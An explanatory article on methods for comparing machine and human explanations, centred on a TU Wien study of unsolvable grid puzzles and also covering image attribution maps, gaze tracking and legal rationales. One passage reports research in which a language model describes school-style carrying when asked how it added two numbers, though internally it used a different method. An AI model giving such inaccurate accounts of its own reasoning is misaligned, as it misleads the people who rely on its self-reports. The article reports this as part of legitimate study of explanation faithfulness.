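# Comparing machine explanations with human explanations of the same problem

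## What is compared, and an example problem

Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why a program produced a particular result. One way to judge the program's explanations is to compare them with people's explanations. Researchers give a program and a group of participants the same problem, have both explain the same result, and check whether the explanations single out the same details. Eiter, Saribatur and Schüller (2019), in *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems*, did this at TU Wien with grid puzzles that have no solution. Other teams have used photographs, court cases and moral dilemmas.

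A machine explanation is anything a program automatically produces to explain a result, such as a region of a grid, a highlighted image or a paragraph of text. A human explanation is usually the set of cells, image areas or words that a participant marks as the reason for the result.

The comparison is between the reasons people and machines give for their answers, and agreement on the answers is a poor guide to agreement on the reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral scenarios to human annotators and seven language models (programs that generate text), and asked for a verdict and the reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of the scenarios, but the reasons matched far less well. When annotators and models chose from a list of ten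 moral principles to explain why an everyday act was wrong, a person's choice and a model's choice overlapped by 0.35 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two people was only a little higher, at 0.42, so a low figure for a machine means little without knowing how much people agree with each other.

### Focus in a puzzle, an image and a text

What these studies compare is focus: the parts of a problem that an explanation singles out as essential.

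In a puzzle, the focus is a handful of cells or pieces. Saribatur, Eiter and Schüller (2022) give the example of an unsolvable Sudoku in their extended abstract *Abstraction for Non-Ground Answer Set Programs*. Someone can see why it is unsolvable while ignoring most of the board. The middle column already contains 6 and 7, so in the sub-region below, both numbers would have to go in the left column, and only one cell there is empty.

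For an image, the machine's focus is usually an attribution map, an overlay showing how much each part is estimated to have influenced the model's output. The human focus may be the areas a person looked at or outlined by hand. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, compared both kinds of human map with the maps of an image-classifying network. They point out that a blank area means something different in a network's map than in a gaze map. The network processes the entire picture, so a blank area in its map contributed nothing to the decision. People see sharply only in a small spot and have to move their eyes, so a blank area in a gaze map is one they did not inspect closely. It may still have mattered, because people can often recognise a kind of scene at a glance.

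In a text, the focus is a set of words or passages. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A model predicted whether the court had found a violation, two extraction methods picked out the passages behind the prediction, and a legal expert picked out passages that supported the outcome. The focus can also be a link between two places in a text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a fact-checking example in which the important link is between "Los Angeles County" and "the most populous county in the USA", and neither phrase is enough alone.

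### Leaving details out

Abstraction simplifies a problem by removing details or by clustering them, treating several as one. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) illustrates both with a made-up rule: a flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, its head is larger than its leaves, and its habitat shows that it needs water. Water and mud both count as such a habitat. We can apply the rule to three flowers with spiky leaves. One grows in water and has a large head, one grows in mud and has a small head, and one grows in sand and has a large head.

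Removal drops the spiky leaves from the explanation because all three flowers have them. Clustering merges two habitats into "water or mud" because both lead to the same conclusion. The shortened rule still classifies all three flowers correctly, which is the test Saribatur and her co-authors set for calling a detail irrelevant. For every case on a stated list, simplifying the case and then solving it must give the same answer as solving it and then simplifying the answer.

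Under the full rule, a smooth-leaved flower has no scent, so the spikes matter. An explanation can leave them out here only because none of the three listed flowers has smooth leaves. Two explainers considering different cases can therefore leave out different details and both be right.

People seem to abstract by removal without being told to. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues had 161 participants steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles around a fixed central wall, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers modeled what an efficient planner would keep in mind, scoring each mental picture of the maze by how well the resulting plan works minus the number of obstacles in the picture. Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles this model kept than of those it dropped. They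 were planning routes, not explaining them, but a person who barely noticed an obstacle is presumably unlikely to mark it later.

### Sufficient and necessary details

Details are sufficient if they guarantee the result regardless of the other details. For example, a flower with spiky leaves, a watery habitat and a large head has a scent, whatever its colour. A detail is necessary if changing it alone would change the result. The large head is necessary here because the same flower with a small head would have no scent.

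Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, state the conditions exactly. Let x be the actual case, f(x) its result and S a set of details. Then S is sufficient if

f(S from x, everything else from z) = f(x), for every possible case z.

Their counterpart for change is the contrastive reason, a set S for which

f(S from z, everything else from x) ≠ f(x), for at least one possible case z.

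A necessary detail is a contrastive reason with a single member.

A sufficient set is informative only if it is small, because all the details of a case together are always sufficient. Some sufficient sets are very small. Suppose, for example, that the task is to colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that linked nodes differ. Four nodes that all link to one another make this impossible, however large the rest of the network is. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, think that revealing such a group would be an adequate explanation, at least for users who know the subject.

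Whether changing a necessary detail alters the result depends on the change. Moving the scented flower from water to mud leaves the result the same, but moving it to sand changes it. Some results can't be overturned by any single change. A small-headed flower growing in sand has no scent, and it would need both a new habitat and a larger head to have one. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) and *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) therefore apply the word "necessary" to minimal sets of details that, if changed in the right way, flip the decision.

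### Three questions a study may be asking

While sufficiency and necessity describe how details bear on a result, plausibility and faithfulness describe the explanation itself. Plausibility is how convincing or human-like an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the machine's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflated the two.

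Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the answer while another works out the last digit. When a user asks how the model got 95, its reply describes the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible, since most people would give the same one, but unfaithful, since the model used a different method.

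A study that compares a machine's focus with people's may test whether the machine explains as people do, whether it reached its result for the reasons people would give, or whether its explanation helps them. Sun treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility (whether an explanation helps users achieve a goal) as separate dimensions of quality. The three questions relate to these dimensions but do not match them one to one.

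Comparing a machine's marks with people's is the most direct way to tell whether the machine explains as people do. It is also a common way to measure plausibility. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), one thing people expect of an explanation is that the model focuses on what a human would focus on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) noted that researchers often measured plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resembled human ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes much the same practice, but objects that several explanations of one result may be valid, so closeness to a single human reference can mislead.

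To find out whether a machine reached its result for the reasons people would give, a study must check both whether the machine's explanation is faithful and whether the reasons it reports match the human ones. Haiku's account of its addition meets only the second condition. In the court cases, Namazov and colleagues found that the extracted passages scored well on tests of faithfulness but differed substantially from the legal experts' reasons. If those tests are sound, the model was predicting violations on grounds that a lawyer would not give. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

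An explanation helps people if they can use it, but its usefulness does not show that it gives the machine's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights had anything to do with how the system reached its answer. A true explanation can also be of little use to anyone. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of findings from the social sciences, reports that likely causes do not correlate strongly with the explanations people find useful.

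### An invented grid

The puzzle below is an illustration, with made-up people and a made-up machine. Cells are written as (row, column). An agent starts at (1,1), in the top-left corner, and moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right. The question is whether it can reach every free cell.

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
1    S  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2    .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
3    .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .
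4    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6    #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
7    x  x  #  .  .  .  .  .
8    x  x  #  .  .  .  .  .
```

S = start   # = obstacle   . = free cell   x = free cell out of reach
```

The agent cannot reach the four free cells in the bottom-left corner, because the obstacles at (6,1) and (6,2) block the way from above and those at (7,3) and (8,3) block it from the right. The other two obstacles, at (2,5) and (3,7), don't cut off any cells, since the agent can walk around them.

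Three people and a machine now explain why some cells are out of reach.

| Who | Cells singled out | What the cells are |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | (6,1), (6,2), (7,3), (8,3) | the four obstacles that seal the corner |
| Person B | (7,1), (7,2), (8,1), (8,2) | the four cells the agent cannot reach |
| Person C | (6,1) | one of the sealing obstacles |
| Machine | (5,1), (5,2), (6,1), (6,2), (7,3), (7,4), (8,3), (8,4) | the four sealing obstacles and four free cells next to them |

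All three people have probably understood the puzzle equally well. Person A has marked what blocks the way and Person B has marked where the trouble is, and their marks share no cells. Person C has marked an obstacle to remove. Without the obstacle at (6,1), the agent could walk straight down the first column and reach the whole corner. Removing any of the other three sealing obstacles would work just as well, so the choice of (6,1) is arbitrary. Participants in the 2019 study by Eiter and colleagues gave explanations of all three kinds.

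The machine's mark has an odd shape because this imaginary program can refine part of the grid only by cutting a square into four equal squares. It cuts the grid into quarters, then cuts the bottom-left quarter into four squares of two by two cells, then cuts the two squares that contain the sealing obstacles into single cells. Those eight single cells are its focus. The other 56 cells stay clustered in five blocks, and both harmless obstacles are merged into the top-right block. The free cells (5,1), (5,2), (7,4) and (8,4) are in the machine's mark only because they share a square with an obstacle.

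## A complete study of unsolvable grid puzzles

Eiter and colleagues presented their grid study at a workshop on explainable AI in 2019. *Abstraction for non-ground answer set programs* (Saribatur, Eiter and Schüller, 2021) gives a fuller account of the same experiments. The team's program simplifies an unsolvable puzzle on its own, without learning from human explanations. They wanted to see whether the part of the grid the program keeps in detail is the part a person would point to.

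The team used four kinds of puzzle. In Reachability, the puzzle in the invented grid, the agent must be able to get to every free cell. In Visitall, the agent must visit every free cell without entering any cell twice. In Knight's Tour, a chess knight must visit every square once, except for some forbidden squares, and return to where it began. Sudoku is the familiar number puzzle. The team generated ten unsolvable instances of each puzzle and designed them so that a troubled area would account for the failure. In the Reachability grids, obstacles surround a group of neighbouring cells. The Visitall grids contain either two dead ends or areas that the agent can enter only through a single cell.

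### The puzzle as a set of rules

The team wrote the puzzles in answer set programming, a way of solving problems by describing what counts as a solution instead of how to find one. The description is a list of rules, and a general-purpose solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them. Each such set, called an answer set, represents one solution, so a problem with no answer set has no solution. In Sudoku, for example, one rule lets the solver guess any number for an empty cell, and other rules reject guesses that repeat a number in a row or column.

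Reachability needs no guessing. In plain words, its rules are:

```
free(C)        if cell C has no obstacle
reachable(C)   if the agent starts at C
reachable(D)   if reachable(C), free(D), and D is next to C
ruled out      if free(C) and not reachable(C)
```

On the invented grid, the third rule marks cells as reachable, working outward from (1,1), until it has marked every free cell except the four in the sealed corner. The last rule then rejects this result, leaving no answer set. This establishes that the puzzle is unsolvable, but "no solution" alone doesn't show where in the grid the problem is.

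### Zooming in

The team's program, mDASPAR, looks for the trouble by starting with almost no detail and adding it back piece by piece. It works on square grids whose side is a power of two, from 4 upwards, and goes through these steps:

1. Cut the grid into four equal blocks and treat each block as one large cell. An 8×8 grid becomes four blocks of 4×4.
2. Rewrite the rules so that they apply to blocks as well as cells.
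3. Search for a solution to this simplified puzzle. If there is none, stop: the current division of the grid is the explanation.
4. If there is one, check whether any solution of the original puzzle matches it. If so, stop, because the original puzzle is solvable.
5. If nothing matches, the solution is false. Cut one of the blocks into four and go back to step 2.

Most of the difficulty is in rewriting the rules, because merging cells leaves some conditions without a definite answer. For two blocks that lie side by side, "D is next to C" is true of some pairs of cells and false of many others. Similarly, a block with an obstacle may also contain free cells. mDASPAR keeps a rule as it is if the condition holds for all the cells concerned. If the answer is mixed, it lets the solver choose whether to draw the rule's conclusion.

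These choices ensure that no real solution is lost, because every real solution has a counterpart at the level of blocks that the simplified rules allow. The simplified rules also allow solutions that match no real one. Saribatur and her co-authors illustrate this with a triangle of three linked nodes, to be coloured so that linked nodes differ. Two colours are not enough for the triangle, but they are enough once two of the nodes are merged, because the merged nodes share a colour.

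This one-sidedness is the reason why failure in the simplified puzzle proves failure in the original. Suppose the original puzzle P had a solution I. Merging the cells mentioned in I would give a solution m(I) of the simplified puzzle P′. So if P′ has no solution, P cannot have one either:

I solves P ⇒ m(I) solves P′, and therefore P′ unsolvable ⇒ P unsolvable.

*Abstraction for Non-Ground Answer Set Programs (Extended Abstract)* states this as its first proposition. The reverse does not hold, as the triangle shows.

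The proof also shows that any other grid with the same single cells and the same facts about each block is unsolvable, because it produces the same simplified rules. The agent can start anywhere in its block, and the obstacles inside a merged block can be arranged in any way. For this reason, Saribatur and colleagues describe the program's explanations as more general.

The team could have applied the last Reachability rule, which forbids unreachable free cells, to whole blocks. They applied it only to single cells because finer divisions were easier to picture and understand. This choice affects what the explanations look like. The simplified puzzle has no single cells at the start, so it always has a solution then, and the program can't stop until it has singled out at least one free cell that the agent cannot reach. The imaginary machine in the invented grid stopped while the four unreachable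 cells were still merged, but mDASPAR would have had to split that block too.

### Choosing a block to split

When the original puzzle is unsolvable, every solution found in step 3 is false, and the check in step 4 serves only to find a good place to split. A plain check would return only "no match". mDASPAR therefore uses a relaxed version of the original rules, in which each violation carries a penalty, and looks for the set of violations with the lowest total penalty that makes the false solution fit. Blocks that appear in the broken rules are candidates for splitting.

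Penalties for breaking rules guide the search. The team set a lower penalty for breaking a prohibition, such as the ban on unreachable cells, than for breaking other rules, because prohibitions are what make these puzzles fail. In the run described below, a breach involving only one cell also carried a large extra penalty, since a single cell cannot be split further.

Sarıbatur's doctoral dissertation, *Abstraction for Reasoning about Agent Behavior with Answer Set Programming* (2019), shows the beginning of a run on an 8×8 grid where six obstacles seal off part of the lower left. In the first false solution, the agent reaches the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left blocks. To make this fit the original rules, the program has to break two of them, the rule that spreads reachability and the ban on unreachable cells. Both lower blocks are candidates for splitting. The program picks the lower-left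 one at random, splits it into four 2×2 blocks, and starts again. The dissertation also shows one division at which the run could end, where each of the six sealing obstacles is a single cell and the obstacles elsewhere remain merged into three blocks.

If the random pick had gone the other way, the program would have added detail in the lower right, where there was nothing to explain. The team ran each experiment ten times and reported both average and best results.

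### Measuring the amount of detail

To compare divisions of a grid, the team defined a cost that rises with the amount of detail. For a grid of side n, let ℓ = log₂(n) − 1, and let rᵢ be the number of blocks of side 2ⁱ in the division. Then

cost = Σ rᵢ (ℓ − i) ÷ Σ (n²/4ⁱ)(ℓ − i), with both sums running from i = 0 to ℓ.

The factor ℓ − i gives smaller blocks more weight. On an 8×8 grid, ℓ is 2, so a single cell counts 2, a 2×2 block counts 1, and a 4×4 block counts 0. The term n²/4ⁱ is the number of blocks of side 2ⁱ that fill the grid, which is 64 for single cells and 16 for 2×2 blocks. The divisor is therefore 64·2 + 16·1 = 144.

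The printed formula has a confusing exponent, 2 to the power −i². Taken literally, it gives 32 blocks of 2×2 in an 8×8 grid, but the worked examples use the correct figure of 16.

The first of the two example divisions has four single cells and three 2×2 blocks, with the rest of the grid in 4×4 blocks. Its score is (4·2 + 3·1)/144 = 11/144 = 0.076. The second has twenty single cells and three 2×2 blocks, and scores (20·2 + 3·1)/144 = 43/144 = 0.299. For comparison, the imaginary machine's division of the invented grid, with eight single cells and two 2×2 blocks, would score 18/144 = 0.125. Splitting the sealed corner as well, as mDASPAR would have to, raises that to 25/144 = 0.174. The maximum score is 128/144 = 0.889, for a grid with every cell singled out.

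The cost measures only how much detail an explanation contains. Two explanations in opposite corners of a grid can have the same cost, so the cost does not show whether the program and a person focus on the same place.

Saribatur and colleagues report the average number of cuts and the average cost for each kind of puzzle, and from these we can estimate how many single cells an average explanation contained. Cutting a 4×4 block adds 4 to the upper sum. Cutting a 2×2 block adds 7, because it replaces a block worth 1 with four single cells worth 8 in total. The last column below gives this estimate, assuming 8×8 grids like those in the worked examples. The other figures are the team's own, for whichever version of the checking step gave the lowest cost in each case.

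| Puzzle | Average cost | Cheapest of ten runs | Cheapest found by a further search | Single cells in an average explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 0.233 | 0.222 | 0.208 | about 15 of 64 |
| Knight's Tour | 0.442 | 0.277 | 0.245 | about 31 of 64 |
| Visitall, as a set of moves | 0.569 | 0.449 | 0.317 | about 40 of 64 |
| Visitall, as a timed plan | 0.712 | 0.569 | 0.360 | about 50 of 64 |

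In Reachability, the program left about three quarters of the grid merged and came close to the simplest explanation known. In Visitall, it usually left most of the grid in full detail, so the explanation barely narrowed the focus. Much simpler explanations existed, but the program didn't find them.

### One puzzle, two encodings

The two Visitall rows in the table cover the same grids, but the team worded the puzzle's rules differently for each. The program's focus changed with the wording.

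In the first version, a solution is a plan of at most 30 numbered time steps. At each step the agent slides any distance in a straight line, and all the cells it passes count as visited. When blocks of different sizes are next to each other, the simplified rules leave a lot undetermined about which slides are possible, so the solver finds false plans that rely on slides the real puzzle doesn't allow. The program then splits the blocks that the latest false plan passed through, wherever they are in the grid. The smaller blocks concentrate around the cause of the unsolvability only when a false plan fails because of an obstacle.

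The second version has no time steps. It borrows from the usual encoding of Knight's Tour and requires a set of moves in which each cell has exactly one move in and one move out. Its false solutions have a different flaw, which is that they cover every cell with several separate routes instead of one.

Visitall instance 10 shows the effect on a single grid, which has areas that the agent can enter only through one cell. The simplified puzzle still had false solutions under both encodings when only these passages and the obstacles beside them were singled out, though a person might think that enough. For the version without time steps, the best explanation singled out all the cells in the areas behind the passages.

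How the program checked false solutions also made a difference. On Sudoku, a two-phase check, which first finds the troublesome rules and then the cells involved, lowered the average cost from 0.696 to 0.476. On the harder puzzles, this check often reached its 50-second limit, and the program then had to choose a block from an unfinished analysis. With the timed plan, 16 runs failed for lack of memory.

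So the cells that mDASPAR singles out depend on the grid, how the rules are written, and how the search for a cut is set up. A participant sees only the grid's obstacles and free cells.

### Ten students and twenty grids

For the comparison with people, the team used only Reachability and Visitall, because in both a person can find why an instance is unsolvable by looking at the obstacles. The team collected explanations from ten computer science PhD students at TU Wien for all ten instances of each puzzle.

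*Towards Comprehensible ASP Reasoning by Means of Abstraction*, a conference talk by Saribatur (2020), gives the instructions for participants. For Reachability, they were asked to "Mark the area which shows the reason for having unreachable cells". For Visitall, they were asked to mark the area that showed why no solution visits all the cells. Participants who saw more than one reason were asked to use a different colour for each.

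The team sorted the answers into expected and unexpected ones. In Reachability, the expected answers marked the obstacles around the unreachable cells, as Person A did in the invented grid. Other answers marked the unreachable cells themselves, as Person B did, or, in instance 10, a single obstacle whose removal would make the grid solvable, as Person C did.

The team then gave the human marks to the program. For each mark, the program kept the marked area in detail, merged the rest of the grid, and tested whether the simplified puzzle had a solution. With the expected Reachability marks, which covered the surrounding obstacles, the simplified puzzle had no solution, so these marks were enough to prove the grid unsolvable. When people had marked only the unreachable cells or the single obstacle, false solutions remained until the program singled out more obstacles.

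This test is sharper than comparing two pictures because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what looks similar. A mark can fail the test and still explain the puzzle well to a person. For example, someone who sees the four unreachable cells marked in the invented grid will notice the obstacles around them without being told.

When the program produced its own explanations for Reachability, it mostly found areas similar to the ones people had marked. Saribatur and colleagues attribute this partly to the simple rules, which involve no guessing.

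Reachability instance 10 was an exception. The participants used the agent's starting cell, in the upper-left corner, to work out why some cells were out of reach. The program's first division placed the agent only somewhere in the upper-left block, and after further cuts its final answer showed a different area in detail than the participants' did. The team could have brought it closer to the human answer by steering the cuts towards the starting cell.

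The program's explanation proves the grid unsolvable for every starting cell in the merged block. The program also found no solution when given the expected human mark for the same grid. The grid therefore had at least two sufficient explanations in different places, so a low overlap between them would not have shown that either was wrong.

In Visitall, the human explanations differed more clearly from the program's. A dead end is a free cell with only one free neighbour. An agent that enters one can't leave without stepping on a cell it has already visited, so a dead end can only be the last stop of the route. If a grid has two dead ends and the agent starts elsewhere, at least one of them stays unvisited. Most participants showed this by marking the two dead-end cells, but not the surrounding obstacles that make them dead ends.

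These marks were far from enough for the program. Even after the team added the surrounding obstacles, the simplified puzzle still had a solution. The cell in front of a dead end was still part of a larger block, so the agent could pass through that block more than once. The program had to single out the neighbouring cells as well before the rules could exclude a second pass. The participants had also used the fact that there is only one cell to go through, but they did not need to mark it.

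A few people marked only one of the two dead ends, which surprised the team. This is also a repair, because the agent could visit the whole grid if that cell were not a dead end.

When a grid had narrow passages instead of dead ends, the expected answer was to mark the passage cells. The team judged the program's explanations for these grids to be quite different from this.

### How human-like the focus is

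In 2019, Eiter and colleagues wrote that the user study "confirms the similarity of the focus points" in machine and human explanations. Two years later, the claim was only that a "small user-study" indicated that the program was capable of a human-like focus. The later wording fits the evidence better but is still somewhat too broad.

The study had only ten participants, all doctoral students of computer science, who have practice in tracing why a formal problem has no solution. They may therefore be more inclined than others to mark causes such as obstacles. It would be interesting to know what a schoolteacher or a twelve-year-old would have marked.

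The papers show only four of the twenty grids, two for each puzzle, each with one expected mark, one unexpected mark and the best explanation the program found. If every student marked every grid, they made at least 200 marks, of which the papers print eight. The papers describe the rest only as the marks of "most of the users" or "some users". Showing the program's best explanation also makes its results look better than they typically were, at least in Visitall, where the average explanation was much more detailed than the best one.

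The team that designed the program judged by eye whether two marks were alike, and the study did not measure the similarity. The only number it gives for an explanation is its cost, and the cost formula does not take location into account.

The study also had no baseline for the similarity, so it's hard to say how impressive the resemblance is. The team built the Reachability grids so that obstacles enclose the unreachable cells, and any method that favours obstacles will do fairly well on them. In the invented grid, a rule that simply marks every obstacle picks six cells, including all four of Person A's. The imaginary machine also includes all four but picks eight cells, so by this measure the crude rule matches Person A more closely than the machine does.

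The study also doesn't report how much the participants agreed with one another. People gave at least three kinds of answer to the same Reachability question, so a program that matched one kind perfectly would disagree with the others. Whether a program is "human-like" therefore depends on which people it is compared with, and by labelling some answers "expected", the team had already chosen the people who answered as it had foreseen.

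The study shows that machine and human explanations can be similar, but only for one kind of puzzle. When the rules were simple and the cause lay in one place, a program that had never seen a human explanation usually singled out an area much like the one people marked, and the marks expected from people were enough for it to prove the puzzle unsolvable. This was not true of Visitall, where the program needed cells that people left out, and its explanations changed with the encoding and on average covered most of the grid. Saribatur and other colleagues later ran experiments on the separate question of whether a simplified explanation helps anyone.

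mDASPAR also relies on its user to define cells. People see cells as soon as they look at a grid, but the program needs rules, written in a prescribed format, that specify which row and column belong together.

Some participants took "the reason" in the team's question to mean the cause, and others took it to mean the remedy. A stricter instruction, such as to mark only the obstacles responsible, would have produced more uniform answers. But Eiter and his co-authors point out that the study would then no longer have examined what people understand by an explanation. They published all the marks along with the program, so readers can still calculate the overlap scores and the agreement among participants.

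## Getting people to show which details they rely on

An elicitation task gets people to show which details they rely on. The TU Wien team had participants mark an area of a grid. Other teams have people rank pieces of an image, uncover a blurred image bit by bit, or look at an image while a camera tracks their eyes. People choose what to show in some of these tasks and reveal it unintentionally in others. Müller and colleagues expect the deliberate tasks to miss details that people use without knowing it, and the spontaneous ones to pick up details that merely caught their eye.

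### Marking an area

Participants outline the part of an image that matters, or highlight words in a text. Each person either marks a cell, pixel or word or leaves it unmarked, so degrees of importance appear only when researchers add up the marks of several people. The task is cheap because it needs only a mouse and works online.

A mark shows what the participant believes was important, but people have limited insight into how they recognise things. Someone asked to mark what makes a picture recognisable as a lighthouse will probably outline the lighthouse, even if the cliffs and the sea helped. When a picture has no main object, the mark can become arbitrary. In the study by Müller and colleagues, some participants outlined all the sand in a desert, and others outlined a small patch. Nobody needs all the sand to recognise a desert, and those who outlined a small patch could have chosen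 any other, much as Person C could have picked any of the four sealing obstacles in the invented grid.

### Ranking pre-cut segments

Researchers can also divide an image into segments beforehand and ask people to rank them by importance. *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) did this with 300 photographs and 377 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers knew which object each photograph showed and chose the segments that mattered for recognising it. The study then scored the same segments for three image-classifying networks using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a network's output among the parts of its input. Because the people and the networks are compared on the same segments, researchers don't have to decide how closely two outlines must match. This method requires many small tasks. The study used more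 than 7,000, including a second stage in which other people guessed the object from the segments.

The workers mostly picked the named object. In a photograph of women in kimonos, the segments that people ranked highest were pieces of the kimono, while the networks' top segments also included faces and hands. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people use more of the surroundings than they acknowledge. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) attribute the workers' choices partly to the task. People asked to order 50 segments by their importance for recognising an object will naturally begin with all the segments that belong to it, so the result reflects how they understand the request more than how they see.

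### Uncovering a blurred image

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, made early use of a task that falls between marking details and simply looking at them. Participants saw a blurred photograph with a question such as "How many players are visible in the image?" and rubbed the mouse over the places they wanted to see sharply. Rubbing the same place again made it sharper, so even one person's map showed degrees of sharpness. About 800 crowd workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 question-image pairs.

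The maps depended on what the participants already knew. The team tried three versions of the task and tested each by asking a second group of people to answer the question from the partly sharpened images.

| What the first group saw | Correct answers by the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred image, no answer | 75.2% |
| Blurred image and the answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, sharp original and the answer | 71.2% |
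| (For comparison: second group sees the sharp original) | 80.0% |

Without the answer, participants often stopped too soon. They might find two players, answer "two" and never uncover the third. With the sharp original beside the blurred copy, they had to imagine what someone who couldn't see the original would need, which they found hard. Das and colleagues settled on the middle version, which showed the answer but not the original, and asked participants to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer. It gave the most useful maps, but because participants already had the answer, the maps show what would convince another person rather than how the participants would have found the answer themselves.

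The team then compared the human maps with those of two question-answering networks of the time, using a correlation where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. The best network map scored 0.26 against the human maps, while two people's maps scored 0.62 against each other. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer scored 0.50, although it had no access to the questions. It did well mostly because it favoured the middle of the picture, where people tend to look and photographers tend to put things. A map that highlighted only the centre scored 0.46. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the viewing program fell to −0.06 and the best network map to 0.11.

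These networks are ten years old, so their scores can't be used to judge current ones. The central blob is still worth including as a baseline in any study of images, because a machine map has to match human focus more closely than the blob does to show much similarity.

### Following the eyes

An eye tracker records the position and length of fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Researchers turn these into a map by giving longer fixations more weight and spreading each one over the small area that people see sharply. Müller and colleagues also discarded fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, reasoning that people use these to find their way around a picture, not to identify what is in it. The method requires a laboratory and a chin rest, and only one participant can be tested at a time. This team lost the eye data of three of its 28 participants because of hardware problems.

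Eye tracking does not depend on people's insight into themselves, but people look at things for reasons other than relevance. Faces, conspicuous objects and the centre of the picture attract their gaze. They also look where something might be, and the tracker records the fixation even if the thing isn't there. Gaze data can miss details that people did rely on, because a person who recognises a beach at a glance may not move their eyes before answering, and the tracker may instead record where they looked while trying to remember which key to press.

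Mouse movements over a blurred image are a cheaper substitute for eye tracking. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis* (2025), which uses them to study news pages, cites a result by Jiang and colleagues. Mouse maps scored 0.86 and eye-tracking maps 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Jiang's participants were exploring the images freely, so the result shows where people look, not what they rely on for an answer.

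### The same people doing three tasks

Müller and colleagues showed 25 people the same 60 photographs three times. Twenty photographs showed one main object (a lighthouse or a windmill), twenty an indoor scene (an office or a dining room) and twenty a landscape (a desert or a wheat field). Participants always pressed a key to name the category. The first time, an eye tracker recorded their spontaneous gaze. The second time, they had to look deliberately at the areas most relevant to their decision, which the team calls gaze-pointing. The third time, they also drew an outline around the relevant area.

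The machine was ResNet-152, a standard image-classifying network. Its attribution maps came from Grad-CAM, which works backwards from the network's score for a category to the image areas that raised it. For each task, the team added up the data from all 25 people and cut every map down to the 5 per cent of the image with the highest weight. All the maps were then the same size, so the overlap score is the share of one map that lies inside the other.

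| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze and network | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gaze-pointing and network | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing and network | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Spontaneous gaze and gaze-pointing | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gaze-pointing and drawing | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

For objects, people's drawings matched the network most closely. People looked at boats near the lighthouse, but nobody outlined one. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze differed from the other tasks. For landscapes, the differences between tasks were too small to be reliable, and all the scores were low. Two randomly placed areas, each covering 5 per cent of the image, would overlap by 0.05 on average, so the drawings of deserts and wheat fields agreed with the network about as well as random patches would.

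The lower half of the table, which compares the same people across tasks, is more troubling for the idea of a single human focus. For landscapes, the areas that these 25 people looked at and the areas they later outlined overlapped by only 0.17. A team that had used only one of these tasks would have published the map from that task as the human one.

Taken together, the participants' outlines covered 74 per cent of the average indoor scene, while spontaneous gaze covered 19 per cent. In an office, one participant would outline the computer screen, another the desk and a third nearly the whole room.

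Some of this depends on how the maps are scored. When the team correlated the full maps instead of cutting them to 5 per cent, drawing was closer to the network than gaze for every type of image, with an average correlation of 0.54 against 0.28 and 0.29 for the two gaze tasks. The team also fixed the order of the tasks to keep the first viewing spontaneous, so the two gaze tasks may look so alike partly because people returned to places they had already found.

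Müller and colleagues recommend outlining when the relevant area is obvious and eye tracking when it is not, because gaze then varies less from person to person. They see little need for gaze-pointing. They also warn against choosing a task because its maps look most like the machine's, which would be circular if the aim is to find out how similar people and machines are.

A task can also be judged by how much a network learns from the human maps it produces, rather than by similarity. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) did this in *VISER*, using a network that had to tell real irises from abnormal eyes and fakes such as printouts and glass eyes. They penalised the network during training whenever its attribution map differed from the human map, then tested it on a type of fake or abnormal eye that was not in the training data. With the threshold set to reject 1 per cent of real eyes,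 a network trained without human maps accepted 78 per cent of the unfamiliar type as real. Training with gaze maps lowered this to between 67 and 70 per cent. Training with hand-drawn marks gave 79 to 80 per cent, no better than training with an automatically produced outline of the iris.

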